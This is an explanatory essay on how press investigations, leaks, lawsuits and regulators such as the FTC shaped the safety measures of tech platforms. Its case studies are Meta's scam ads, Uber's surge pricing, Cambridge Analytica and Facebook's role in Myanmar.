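# How Journalism and Regulators' Investigations Have Shaped the Safety Measures of Tech Platforms

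## How outside scrutiny reaches a company's safety plans

A technology platform is an online service run by a private company, such as Facebook, YouTube or Uber, that large numbers of people use to publish, trade, travel or talk. The company decides how to protect those people, including what they may post, which advertisements to refuse and how many staff read complaints. A safeguard is any change the company makes to a product, rule, staffing level or internal procedure to prevent a harm. Companies have often added safeguards only after an exposure, when a news report, leak, lawsuit or official inquiry makes a harm public. This is called incident-driven safety, while anticipatory safety means looking for hazards before they hurt anyone. The incident-driven cases range from Facebook's rules on personal data in the 2010s to the AI chatbots and image generators of 2026. In these cases, the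 company usually starts out knowing of more problems than it intends to fix that year.

### How a company ranks its own problems

American law leaves much of the choice to the company, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act shields online services from liability for most of what their users post. For *The New Governors* (2018), the legal scholar Kate Klonick asked the people who had written the early rules at Facebook and YouTube why they removed anything. They cited corporate responsibility and American ideas of free speech, but Klonick considers advertising revenue the main reason. Users spend less time on a site if they keep seeing gore or abuse, and they lose trust in it if it deletes too much. Few people made these decisions at first. Facebook had no specialised moderation team until November 2009, five years after its founding, and that team had about twelve people. Jud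 Hoffman, the lawyer who led its policy work, had to weigh harm to users against public relations and the wishes of advertisers.

Many more departments now have a say in a company's safety plans. At Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, legal, public policy and engineering staff and the chief ethicist approved the rules for chatbots, according to internal documents that Reuters reporters saw in 2025. Their series, collected in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*, also gives an unusually close view of a safety roadmap, the list of safeguards a company plans to build, in order of priority.

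In 2022 Meta classed scam advertisements as a "low severity" problem, a matter of bad user experience. Staff concentrated on swindlers who impersonated celebrities or big brands, because those scams upset public figures and advertisers, which threatened revenue. Meta lost very little when an unknown fake shop cheated a user. It also earned money from scam ads, and projected that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the estimate "rough and overly-inclusive". In the first half of 2025 the team that vetted advertisers could not take any action that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of revenue, about $135 million. Stone said this was not a hard limit.

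The strongest safeguard was to verify every advertiser's identity. Meta staff believed they could do this in any country in under six weeks. They estimated that it would cost about $2 billion and that Meta could also lose up to 4.8% of its revenue from advertisers who failed the check. Meta chose what the documents call a "reactive only" stance and would accept universal verification only where lawmakers required it. Stone disputes that the company acts only when forced. But staff had calculated that the legally riskiest scam ads brought in $3.5 billion every six months, almost certainly more than any regulatory settlement would cost.

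Outsiders change a company's safety priorities mainly by changing sums like these. The reputational side is harder to quantify, and the best account of it comes from Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook fired in 2020. *Facebook whistleblower* (Ortutay, 2021) recounts that Zhang spent her last day posting a 7,800-word memo about governments that used fake accounts to influence the public in countries such as Azerbaijan and Honduras. In a passage quoted by Rappler, she wrote that short-term decisions were "largely motivated by PR and the potential for negative attention". According to HuffPost India, she was told at a 2020 summit that anything in the New York Times or the Washington Post would get a higher priority. Facebook replied, in a statement also carried by HuffPost India, that it investigates each issue carefully. Zhang was only one employee, and newly dismissed, but the Meta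 papers on scams, which come from other departments and later years, suggest the same pattern.

If she was right, harms in countries that American newspapers seldom cover will take longest to be addressed. Facebook did have its own process for such countries. Platformer's *The tier list* describes leaked documents on how the company ranked countries for protection, using an approach to "at-risk countries" that it began developing in 2019.

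### Four routes in

Reporters cannot compel a company to answer questions, but they can test its products without permission. In November 2025, Jeff Horwitz of Reuters built a flimsy cryptocurrency website and told several advertising agencies, some of them listed in Meta's own partner directory, that he wanted to run banned ads. None refused. For $30 or less per account, he got ads onto Facebook and Instagram that promised a return of 10% a week. More than 20,000 users saw them, and over three dozen wrote to him. Meta deleted the partner directory shortly before the story ran. Reporters can also go to victims and their families, who may have evidence they are free to share, such as chat transcripts. Questions sent before publication can be enough to prompt a change. In August 2025, Reuters asked Meta about passages in its chatbot rules, and Meta removed them that same month.

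Outside testing cannot show what a company knew, when it knew it, or which remedy it rejected, so someone has to leak that information. One leak can supply many newsrooms. When a consortium published its stories on the internal documents known as the Facebook Papers, Nieman Lab pointed to a running list that had already reached 40 pieces. But leaks are incomplete. Meta cut banned advertising from China by about half in late 2024 and then disbanded the team responsible, after "follow-up from Zuck" (chief executive Mark Zuckerberg), according to one document. Reuters could not find out what Zuckerberg had said. Meta spokesman Andy Stone says Zuckerberg told staff to redouble their efforts.

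A lawsuit could settle a dispute like that one. If an American civil case survives early attempts to dismiss it, it moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and let the other question its witnesses under oath. If a leaker took only part of a file, a plaintiff can demand the rest. But this process is slow and uncertain. Section 230 defeats many claims before discovery begins, judges can keep the documents sealed, and a settlement may end the case before anyone testifies in public.

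In an official inquiry, investigators can compel answers before anyone has filed a case, and they can ask several competitors the same questions. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, generally keeps its investigations non-public until it files a complaint, but some become known earlier. CBS News reported one on September 30, 2026, in *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

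Governments can also threaten to fine companies that don't act, as Taiwan did. Its regulators told Meta in 2024 to verify all advertisers or pay $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. Meta staff calculated that the fines would exceed the company's entire profit in Taiwan, and Meta complied. Meta did less in Japan, which threatened such a rule but did not impose it. Meta staff realised that Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching the company's public Ad Library, so they ran the same searches and deleted the scam ads they found. The aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Stone points out that deletion also takes the ads off the platform, but this method removes scams most thoroughly from the sample that regulators were checking.

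One kind of scrutiny can lead to another. Reuters published its first story on scam ads on Meta's platforms on November 6, 2025. Two senators then asked federal agencies to investigate, and the attorney general of the US Virgin Islands cited the reporting in a lawsuit in December. By the end of the year, the European Commission had sent Meta a formal request for information.

### Consent orders and 6(b) orders

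Two of the FTC's instruments recur in the history of platforms, and the FTC (2025) explains both in an overview of its powers.

A consent order is a binding settlement. When the FTC has reason to believe a company has broken the law, it can issue a complaint. The company may then sign an agreement in which it accepts duties and gives up its right to challenge them in court, without admitting liability. The FTC normally takes public comments for thirty days before it decides whether to make the order final. After that, each violation exposes the company to a civil penalty set by a federal court, whereas breaking a voluntary promise made in a press release carries no such penalty of its own. The FTC monitors all its orders for compliance.

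The FTC can issue an order under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act without accusing a company of wrongdoing. A 6(b) order requires the company to answer written questions about its business, conduct and management, and the FTC may issue one for a general study with no enforcement purpose. The company can petition to narrow or quash the order, but if it fails to answer, it eventually owes a penalty for each day of default. The FTC may publish findings in the public interest, but the statute (text on govinfo) forbids it to release trade secrets, and confidential commercial information has similar protection. The study usually leads to a report, such as the one issued on January 17, 2025, on partnerships between AI developers and the largest cloud companies, including Alphabet and Amazon (FTC, 2025). Such a study can explain how an industry works, but it does not require any company to change.

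### Shock, indignation, exception

Most outside pressure never leads to a formal order. *Public Platforms*, a 2016 paper by the media scholars Ananny and Gillespie, describes what tends to happen instead. The process starts with a "public shock", an incident that draws enough criticism to challenge how a platform works. The press or the people affected express indignation, and sometimes a regulator takes up the issue. The company then grants an "exception", a limited concession that leaves its normal practices in place.

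Their main example is Uber, the ride-hailing company. On October 29, 2012, New York City shut its subway ahead of Hurricane Sandy, and flooding kept many tunnels closed after the storm. Demand for cars jumped. Uber used surge pricing, an algorithm that multiplies the base fare when demand is high, and many fares reportedly more than doubled. Users complained of price gouging. Uber at first replied that higher fares would bring out more drivers, but on November 1 it backed down. It dropped the surcharge, paid drivers double and gave up its own 20% cut. The offer ended a day later and reportedly cost Uber $100,000.

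New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, opened an investigation and in July 2014 announced an agreement with Uber to limit fares during emergencies and other "abnormal disruptions of the market". Uber would keep fares below those of the three most expensive days of the previous two months. It applied the cap throughout the United States but not abroad. That December a gunman took hostages in central Sydney, and people trying to leave the area faced fares up to four times the usual level. After another outcry, Uber offered free rides and refunds, and later apologised.

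Ananny and Gillespie see several limits to public outcry. It usually concerns one platform and one incident, although the same thing could happen elsewhere or in another form. Its demands are often vague. It fades once the company responds or reporters move on, and it may even relieve the frustration that would otherwise have built support for a lasting rule. Users of a personalised service also have trouble telling how many others have met the same problem. The exception, a cap on fares in emergencies, implied that surge pricing was acceptable the rest of the time. It also left open what counted as an emergency, and when a blizzard threatened New York, Uber said it would apply the limit only if officials declared a state of emergency. Ananny and Gillespie's guess, a reasonable one, is that Uber had agreed to a ceiling it would rarely reach. Even so, the attorney general used a few days of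 anger to get a national limit on prices, which is more than the complaints alone had achieved.

### How pressure enters the rules

Content rules change more often than fares do, and Klonick traces four influences on them: government requests, media coverage, civil society groups, and daily moderation, which keeps turning up cases the rules don't cover. In her account, media coverage plays a smaller part than one might expect, changing policy mostly when users organise around it or a public figure is involved.

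In September 2016 Facebook removed a famous Vietnam War photograph that the Norwegian author Tom Egeland had posted. It showed a nine-year-old girl running naked from a napalm attack. Facebook then removed copies posted by the editor of the newspaper Aftenposten and by Norway's prime minister. The editor published an open letter to Zuckerberg on the paper's front page. Within hours Facebook's chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, admitted a mistake and promised to rewrite the rules. Facebook had probably removed the same picture thousands of times before and, as far as Klonick could discover, had never restored it for anyone less prominent.

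This seems at odds with Zhang's claim that a story in the right newspaper was enough, but Klonick asked how written rules change, while Zhang described which cases staff picked up first. Moving a case up a queue is much easier than rewriting a policy, so press coverage alone may well get a case handled sooner without changing the rules.

### Followed or caused

An exposure caused a safeguard if, without it, the company would not have added the safeguard, or would have done so later or in a weaker form. It is easy to mistake a safeguard that merely followed an exposure for one the exposure caused, because platforms change constantly. Ananny and Gillespie warn against imagining a stable "business-as-usual" that a shock interrupts, and Klonick found Facebook revising its internal moderation rules all the time. Some change is therefore likely to follow any scandal. Companies can also present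 a long-planned feature as a response to critics, or a forced one as something they had always intended.

In some cases, the evidence suggests that outside scrutiny caused the change. Meta confirmed that it cut the chatbot passages after Reuters asked about them, so another explanation is unlikely. The evidence from Taiwan is nearly as clear, because Meta introduced full verification there under threat of fines while cancelling a plan to announce the same measure worldwide. It is less clear how much verification helped. Taiwan's digital ministry credits its stricter regime with a 96% fall in investment scam ads, but that regime also included a government scanning system and a portal for citizens' reports. In Meta's own tests, verification immediately reduced scam ads by no more than 29%, and some of the blocked ads were shown to users in other countries instead.

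Meta says user reports of scam ads fell by 58% in the eighteen months before November 2025. Earlier pressure from regulators might have caused the fall, but Reuters' story that November came too late to have done so. Researchers have also looked for a statistical link between news coverage and policy changes across many cases.

The most useful facts about a single case are three dates: when someone first warned the company, when the harm became public, and when the company introduced the safeguard. If the company did nothing for years after the warning, then acted within days of a news story, that suggests the story mattered. It does not prove it, because the company may already have been building the safeguard when the story ran.

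## Cambridge Analytica and Facebook's rules on personal data

Facebook had already announced its main safeguard for personal data in April 2014, some twenty months before the press exposed the harm. Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, most of whom had never dealt with the firm. The press reported this in 2015 and again in 2018, but only the 2018 reports led to further limits on apps, a record penalty and a twenty-year order.

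### From a quiz to tens of millions of profiles

In the early 2010s, a Facebook user who installed an outside developer's app could share their friends' information with it, as well as their own, without the friends' consent. According to the FTC, even the strictest choice on Facebook's main privacy page did not stop this sharing, and friends had to find a separate page of app settings to opt out. The FTC also alleged that Facebook generally did not screen developers, and that it asked them to accept its terms but enforced those terms inconsistently, often depending on whether it profited from the developer.

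Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University, used this access in 2014 through an app called thisisyourdigitallife. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, later reconstructed the process from seized computers, emails and interviews. The ICO (2020) account, together with press reports on how Kogan recruited people, gives these steps:

1. Kogan paid people on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, about a dollar each to fill in a questionnaire and log in with Facebook.
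2. The app copied each person's profile and "likes", and did the same for any friends who had not opted out.
3. From the people who had taken the quiz, Kogan worked out which likes went with which personality traits. He could then score the friends, who had answered no questions.
4. His company, Global Science Research, matched the scores to American voter records by name, date of birth and location. The records belonged to SCL, Cambridge Analytica's parent company.
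5. SCL used the combined file to predict the party leanings of about 30 million voters and to find clusters of similar people whom campaigns could target with advertising.

Nearly all of the people whose data the app collected were friends of its users. The FTC's (2019) complaint against Cambridge Analytica puts the app's direct users at 250,000 to 270,000. Facebook users had about 340 friends on average in 2014, according to Guardian reporting reprinted in Gawker's *Ted Cruz Bought Personal Data on Tens of Millions of Americans*. Multiplying the two gives up to 92 million friendships, but the number of friends affected was lower because many were friends with more than one app user and some had opted out. The FTC estimated that number at 50 to 65 million. Facebook's upper estimate was 87 million people worldwide, from about 300,000 users. In Britain, fewer than 2,000 people used the app,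 but it collected data on at least a million.

### A safeguard with a year's delay

Facebook had an early warning about this kind of sharing. The FTC filed a complaint in 2011 and settled it with a consent order, finalized in August 2012, that barred Facebook from misrepresenting how far it shared personal information. In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps could no longer collect data about users' friends, but it privately told developers with existing apps that they could continue for another year. The FTC found that Kogan qualified because he had repurposed an existing app.

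On May 6, 2014, Kogan asked Facebook to extend his access for research beyond that year. Facebook refused because the request broke its terms, but it left his app running. On or around June 4, his company signed the contract to sell data to SCL. Facebook had therefore recognised the hazard and chosen a remedy before the company agreed to the sale. Closing access at once would probably have prevented most of what followed.

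### Why the 2015 story failed

The Guardian's Harry Davies reported on December 11, 2015, that Senator Ted Cruz's presidential campaign was using data harvested from millions of people without their consent. Other outlets covered it as a campaign story. Fortune's article the same day was headlined *Ted Cruz’s Secret Weapon* (Leswing, 2015). Mother Jones' *Don’t Blame Ted Cruz for Facebook’s Sins* (2015) described psychological profiling of voters as "practically old hat", although its headline blamed Facebook.

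Cruz's campaign kept working with Cambridge Analytica and, The Guardian reported, was directing around 20% of its spending to the firm's data scientists by early 2016. Facebook took limited steps to get the data back and did not alert the people affected. SCL staff searched their servers for the data in early 2016, but the firm did not certify that it had deleted everything until April 2017, and the ICO found that SCL employees were confused about how well the deletion had worked. According to the SEC, the US securities regulator, Facebook continued to tell investors that user data might be misused for more than two years after it knew of a real case. Facebook later paid $100 million to settle with the SEC.

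The Texas Tribune (2018) noted that Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica on Friday, March 16, 2018, just ahead of new reports. The New York Times and the Observer, the Guardian's Sunday sister paper, published them that weekend. Christopher Wylie, a former insider who had worked on obtaining the data, spoke to the Observer under his own name. The paper also had documents showing that Facebook had known of the harvesting since late 2015. Within days, Britain's Channel 4 News aired undercover footage of Cambridge Analytica's executives. Mark Zuckerberg testified before Congress within weeks, and Cambridge Analytica closed that year.

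The harm had hardly changed since 2015, when the Guardian reported that it involved tens of millions of people. But Cambridge Analytica had moved on from Cruz, who lost, to Donald Trump, who was now president. The change of client can't be the whole explanation, because an encyclopedia article, *Cambridge Analytica*, lists further reports from November 2016 onward, and Facebook still did not suspend the firm for more than a year. The reports of March 2018 also drew on a witness and documents, and several newsrooms published together. They shifted the focus from a campaign's methods to Facebook's silence. One case can't prove it, but that silence seems to have mattered a great deal. Facebook had not told the people whose data was taken, so by 2018 it could no longer answer that it had already fixed the problem.

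### What Facebook changed

Zuckerberg promised to investigate other apps that had held large amounts of user data. Facebook also said it would cut off an app's access to a person's data if that person had not used the app for 90 days. It closed some remaining exceptions to the 2014 rule as well, though not until June 2018, according to the FTC. These measures followed the reports so closely that the reports very likely prompted or at least hastened them. But the European Union's new data protection law took effect in May 2018, so Facebook would have had to review some of its practices anyway.

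Neither promise held up well. The FTC later alleged that some apps kept receiving data from inactive users until mid-2020. The results of the app investigation were not made public for five years, until a lawsuit forced the release of an internal report that Meta had fought to keep sealed. Kint (2026) writes in a critical commentary, *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, that tens of thousands of developers with access to user data had links to countries including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. Access does not prove misuse, but the investigation was meant to uncover this sort of finding. In September 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had wilfully lied 26 times, including about this investigation, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

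The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, which was then the legal maximum and equal to about six minutes of the company's 2018 revenue. Facebook appealed, settled and paid in November 2019.

### The 2019 order

The FTC had more leverage because of its earlier consent order. It could treat the sharing of friends' data as a violation of the 2012 terms, and on July 24, 2019, it announced a $5 billion penalty, about a month of Facebook's revenue and the largest that any company had ever faced for violating consumers' privacy. The new order runs for twenty years and also covers Instagram and WhatsApp. It requires Facebook to:

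- set up a privacy committee of independent directors, whom Zuckerberg cannot dismiss on his own
- appoint compliance officers whom only that committee can remove
- have Zuckerberg and those officers separately certify compliance every quarter and every year, with civil and criminal penalties for a false statement
- review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before introducing it, and record its decisions
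- accept an outside assessor, subject to FTC approval, who gathers evidence independently and reports on the privacy programme every two years
- report any incident that compromises the data of 500 or more users within 30 days of discovering it
- remove developers who will not certify that they follow its rules or cannot justify their need for particular data
- run a data security programme, encrypt passwords and stop asking new users for the passwords to their email accounts
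- obtain consent before using facial recognition in ways it had not disclosed, and keep phone numbers given for account security out of advertising.

Several of these duties have little to do with quiz apps. The review before launch is an anticipatory safeguard that Facebook took on because of a scandal. The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement by three votes to two. The two dissenters thought it did not go far enough, according to the FTC's *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* (2024).

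The order took effect in April 2020. In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of breaking it, citing several gaps the assessor had found in the privacy programme, developers' continued access to user data, and a fault that had let some children using the Messenger Kids chat app talk to people their parents had not approved. The FTC proposed to ban Meta from profiting from the data of anyone under 18, and to stop it from launching products until the assessor confirmed that the programme had no material gaps. Meta called the allegations "without merit" and told The Record that it had spent more than $5.5 billion on privacy since 2019.

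Since then, Meta and the FTC have mostly argued over who may change the order. A federal court approved the settlement, but the detailed duties were in an attachment that the FTC then issued as its own order. Meta says only the court can alter them. District Judge Timothy Kelly decided in November 2023 that he had no jurisdiction over the attachment, but the appeals court reversed him on May 16, 2025. In *United States v. Facebook, Inc*, Judge Randolph (2025) held that the attachment was part of the court's order and sent the case back without deciding whether the FTC could modify it. Early in 2026, Meta renewed its request to block the FTC, according to MediaPost's *Meta Renews Battle With FTC Over Teen Data*. The government replied in April that Meta had settled under a law that lets the agency revise its own orders, as reported in MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt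 to stop reopening* (2026). The parties were still arguing the point at a hearing in November, covered in Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*. The assessor detected problems, as the order intended, but more than three years after the FTC made its accusations, nobody has ruled on whether they are true.

### Did the attention match the harm?

Cambridge Analytica's methods were more ordinary than much of the alarm in 2018 suggested, according to the ICO's final letter to Parliament, dated October 2, 2020. Much of that alarm rested on the idea that the company could steer voters by exploiting their personalities, and Wylie spoke of targeting people's "inner demons". The ICO found that SCL mostly used free, widely available software and data that anyone could buy. Its advertised 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults appeared to be an exaggeration.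 Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them but were probably much less accurate on anyone else, and some employees doubted the company's public claims.

The ICO could not determine whether any particular campaign had used Kogan's data. It found that the data could not have been used in Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, because the data Kogan had passed on was about American voters. Some newspapers took the ICO's letter as an acquittal. Byline Times (2020) objected that it was a limited reply to a parliamentary committee and that informed critics had never made the referendum claim in that form. The objection has some merit, since the ICO also found careless security and said the firm's data practices would probably have led to further action if it had stayed in business. Denham (2020), in *Elizabeth Denham on the conclusion of the ICO’s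 investigation*, gave journalists part of the credit for exposing these practices.

The public worried most that Cambridge Analytica had changed votes, but the evidence for this is weak. There is strong evidence that Facebook let outsiders take data without people's knowledge, and the FTC's order addresses this problem.

The size of that harm is harder to judge. A copied profile has no agreed price, and the penalties vary widely. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay 46 states and two territories $459 million over Cambridge Analytica, Kint reports, as part of a larger settlement about children. New Mexico went to trial alone, and on October 21 a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion, five times the FTC's penalty. Meta will appeal. Its lawyers told the jury that in five years of gathering evidence the state had found only one other instance of a data breach, according to ABC News' *Meta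 ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion* (2026).

Tighter access also hindered researchers who had done nothing wrong. Kogan was an academic who had asked for data in the name of research, and social scientists used similar interfaces to study public posts and comments. Facebook restricted many of those interfaces in April 2018, which protected users from similar misuse but made it harder for outsiders to find other harms on the platform without a leak. Facebook instead offered selected academics a prepared dataset on shared links through a new body called Social Science One, but the full version did not arrive until February 2020.

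## Facebook in Myanmar

In March 2018, days before the new Cambridge Analytica stories appeared, UN investigators said publicly that Facebook had helped to spread hatred in Myanmar. The targets were the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the west of the country. Myanmar is largely Buddhist and denies most Rohingya citizenship. In August 2017, after Rohingya insurgents attacked police stations, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson, and some 700,000 people fled. Activists had been warning Facebook about incitement since November 2013, but the company introduced most of its safeguards in 2018, after the worst of the violence.

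### How Facebook became the internet

In 2012 only about 1% of people in Myanmar used the internet, because the junta that had ruled for decades kept the country isolated. Reuters, in *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018), described how quickly this changed. In 2013 the government let two foreign companies compete with the state telephone company, and the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2. By 2016 nearly half the population had a mobile subscription, and most subscribers bought smartphones.

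Phone companies in Myanmar attracted customers by letting them use Facebook without paying for data. Lars Erik Tellmann, who ran the Norwegian company Telenor's business there, said this was entirely Telenor's idea. Many people used no other site, and the government announced the president's resignation on Facebook. Facebook had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar in 2015 and 18 million by 2018.

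Facebook wanted this kind of growth, though it had not planned to dominate Myanmar. In August 2013 Mark Zuckerberg announced a plan to bring the internet to billions of people in developing countries, but the company was much slower to hire people who could read what its new users wrote.

### What people told the company

In June 2012, riots between Buddhists and Rohingya killed at least 80 people, and posts attacking the Rohingya appeared on Facebook. One nationalist group called its page the "Kalar Beheading Gang", using a slur for Muslims. Aela Callan, an Australian documentary maker then studying at Stanford, raised the problem in November 2013 with Elliott Schrage, Facebook's vice president of communications and public policy. He referred her to the company's internet access project and to two officials, one of whom worked with civil society groups. Callan says none of them could deal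 with the actual problem.

In 2014, the researcher Matt Schissler and other activists sent Facebook specific examples, including a page whose title contained a promise to "genocide all of the Muslims", which Facebook removed. Activists and Facebook staff also discussed problems in a private Facebook group. In one case, a user had posted a photograph of an aid worker and called him a traitor to the nation. A member of the group reported it, and Facebook replied that the photograph broke no rules. The activists complained for six weeks before an employee explained that the member had reported the photograph but not the comment above it. Facebook eventually took the post down.

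The government complained too. In July 2014 a false rumour that a Muslim man had raped a Buddhist woman spread on Facebook and elsewhere, and two men died in riots in Mandalay. Officials briefly blocked Facebook and asked Chris Tun, a consultant at Deloitte, to contact the company. Facebook promised to act on reports sent by email, but Tun found that the government had to translate the posts into English first.

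In March 2015, Schissler spoke about anti-Muslim violence to more than a dozen employees at Facebook's headquarters. David Madden, founder of the Yangon technology hub Phandeeyar, gave a similar talk there two months later. He and his colleagues contacted the company "many dozens" of times over the following years. In September 2017, during the army's campaign, local groups were still alerting Facebook to dangerous messages. Zuckerberg later told Vox that Facebook's systems had detected the messages. Phandeeyar and five other groups replied in an open letter in April 2018, "We believe your system, in this case, was us," and Zuckerberg apologised.

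Much of this history comes from the people who warned Facebook, but Reuters also saw emails and messages from the private group. Mia Garlick, Facebook's policy director for the region, conceded that the company had been "too slow to respond" to the warnings. Facebook usually dealt with the individual pages or photographs that people reported, while the activists were asking it to build a system that would find such content without their help.

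### Few reviewers and poor tools

In 2014 Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. By 2015 it had about four, or one for every 1.8 million users in Myanmar. Accenture, the contractor that ran a review centre in Manila, at first had only English speakers to check posts from Myanmar. One former worker there said when staff could not understand a post, they passed the problem back to Facebook. Accenture had moved the operation to Kuala Lumpur by 2016. By June 2018 it had about 60 people reviewing Myanmar content, or one for every 300,000 users, but Facebook still had no employees in Myanmar.

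These reviewers worked through a queue of posts, most of which users had reported, and did not search for hate speech themselves, so a post that nobody reported could stay up for years. At first the reporting form was in English, which most people in Myanmar do not speak. Facebook later added a Burmese interface with the help of volunteer translators. In August 2018, the Facebook blog post *Update on Myanmar* (Su, 2018) acknowledged that users still reported little of the harmful material in Burmese.

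Automated detection should have made up for some of this, but Burmese posed an unusual technical problem. Computers store each character as a number, and most of the world uses the Unicode standard to assign those numbers. Most people in Myanmar used an older font called Zawgyi, which encodes Burmese differently. Facebook's *Integrating autoconversion* explains that text written in one system looks garbled in the other. Software that detects slurs therefore has to handle both.

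Facebook's machine translation of Burmese was also poor. Reuters found a Burmese post from August 2017 that urged people to kill every "kalar" they saw in Myanmar. Facebook's translation feature rendered it as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar." Facebook said it used a different system to detect hate speech, although an official admitted that its systems had trouble processing Burmese script. Problems with how the script was encoded would have slowed any company down, but they do not explain why Facebook had only four people who could read Burmese.

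### The exposures of 2018

Marzuki Darusman, chairman of the UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar, told reporters in March 2018 that social media had played a "determining role" there. Reuters' *U.N. Investigators Cite Facebook Role in Myanmar Crisis* (2018) quotes him as saying that "social media is Facebook, and Facebook is social media". Yanghee Lee, the UN's special rapporteur on Myanmar, feared that Facebook had "turned into a beast".

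Zuckerberg promised American senators in April 2018 that Facebook would hire dozens more Burmese speakers, though they had called him mainly to discuss user data and Russian interference in the 2016 election. The Cambridge Analytica scandal thus gave Myanmar's activists a better opportunity to embarrass him than they had ever created themselves.

Reuters tested the promise four months later and published its findings on August 15. With the Human Rights Center at the UC Berkeley School of Law, it had collected more than 1,000 posts, comments, images and videos that attacked the Rohingya or other Muslims in Myanmar. Almost all were in Burmese, and some had been on Facebook for six years. Eleven days after Zuckerberg's testimony, one commenter had urged people to burn a boatload of refugees. The vast majority were still online in early August. When Reuters sent some of them to Facebook, the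 company removed them and said they all broke its rules.

Reuters did not explain how it had searched, so the collection cannot show what share of Burmese posts were hateful or how much Facebook had already removed. It did show that Facebook was failing to enforce its own rules, because a small team of outsiders had found material that the company's system had missed for years.

On August 27 the UN mission published a report calling for Myanmar's senior generals to be prosecuted for genocide. The mission described Facebook's response as "slow and ineffective" but acknowledged some recent improvement, according to Silicon Republic. It asked for an independent investigation into how much violence Facebook posts had caused, CyberScoop reported. In September the mission released more detailed findings. The Intercept (2018) drew attention to one case in which Facebook had dismissed five UN complaints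 about calls to murder a human rights worker.

### What Facebook did, and when

Facebook banned 20 people and organisations on the day of the UN report, including the army's commander-in-chief, Min Aung Hlaing, and the army's television network. Facebook also began removing pages that the military secretly ran. Facebook (2018) listed three rounds of removals.

| Date in 2018 | What Facebook removed | Followers | What led to the removal |
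|---|---|---|---|
| August 27 | 52 pages, 18 Facebook accounts and 1 Instagram account | Almost 12 million | UN and other expert findings on abuses, and Facebook's own investigation of covert military pages |
| October 15 | 13 pages and 10 accounts | About 1.35 million | Facebook's investigation, with information from The New York Times |
| December 18 | 425 pages, 17 groups, 135 Facebook accounts and 15 Instagram accounts | About 2.5 million for the pages | Facebook's continuing investigation |

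The October removals are the clearest case of journalism leading to a safety measure. The New York Times had found that the military was behind pages that claimed to be about beauty, entertainment or pop stars. Fleishman (2018) reported that Facebook banned the pages the day the story ran and thanked the newspaper for sharing its findings.

*An Independent Assessment of the Human Rights Impact of Facebook in Myanmar* (Warofka, 2018), a post by a Facebook policy manager on November 5, 2018, described the company's other measures. Facebook had hired 99 reviewers who were native speakers of Myanmar's languages and aimed to have 100 by the end of the year. It had begun to remove misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence, and it limited the spread of graphic posts and dehumanising comments while reviewers checked them. New users could no longer choose Zawgyi for Facebook's menus,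 and engineers were working on a converter between the two encodings.

In the third quarter of 2018, Facebook acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar. It had found 63% of them before any user reported them, up from 13% in the last quarter of 2017. This was probably a great improvement, but the percentage covers only the hate speech that Facebook caught, not the posts that both its software and its users missed. Software can also account for a large share of removals without finding much if users seldom report anything.

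The August exposures can't have caused most of that rise. The rate had already reached 52% in the second quarter, and Accenture had about 60 reviewers in June, two months before the Reuters investigation. The UN statements in March, the activists' letter and Zuckerberg's promise to the Senate are more likely causes, though some of the work may have begun before them.

Facebook had also commissioned a human rights assessment from BSR, a non-profit consultancy, before the UN asked for an independent investigation. BSR worked on it from May to September 2018 and interviewed 60 people in Myanmar as well as Facebook employees. Facebook paid for the work, but BSR kept editorial control. It concluded that before 2018 Facebook had not done enough to prevent people from using the platform to incite violence. BSR recommended regular data on enforcement in Myanmar and a separate human rights policy,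 which Facebook said it was "looking into". Many newspapers treated the publication as a confession. Opinio Juris' *Human rights impact assessment in Myanmar* (2018) called the assessment "anodyne" and argued that its findings gave a different impression.

Much of Facebook's 2018 programme dealt with finding and deleting harmful posts. In September 2022, Amnesty International argued that Facebook had itself amplified the hatred, and rejected the company's position that malicious people had misused a neutral platform, according to PBS News' *Amnesty report finds Facebook amplified hate ahead of Rohingya massacre in Myanmar* (2022). If Amnesty is right, more reviewers would only partly help, because a recommendation system can spread a post widely before a reviewer sees it.

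### Did other countries benefit?

Internal documents leaked in 2021 suggest that Facebook still devoted far more effort to the United States than to other countries. The New York Times reported that October that one document assigned the United States 87% of the company's budget for time spent classifying misinformation and the rest of the world 13%, although North Americans made up only about 10% of daily users. Facebook spokesman Andy Stone replied that the figures were incomplete because they excluded the company's outside fact-checkers, most of whom were based abroad.

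Stone's objection matters because fact-checkers are also a safeguard. The figures also cover only misinformation, so they do not show how Facebook divided its work on hate speech. But the company needs separate staff and software for each language, and a small budget has to cover many more languages outside the United States. Warofka acknowledged that even within Myanmar, the encoding problem had left Facebook with less support for languages other than Burmese.

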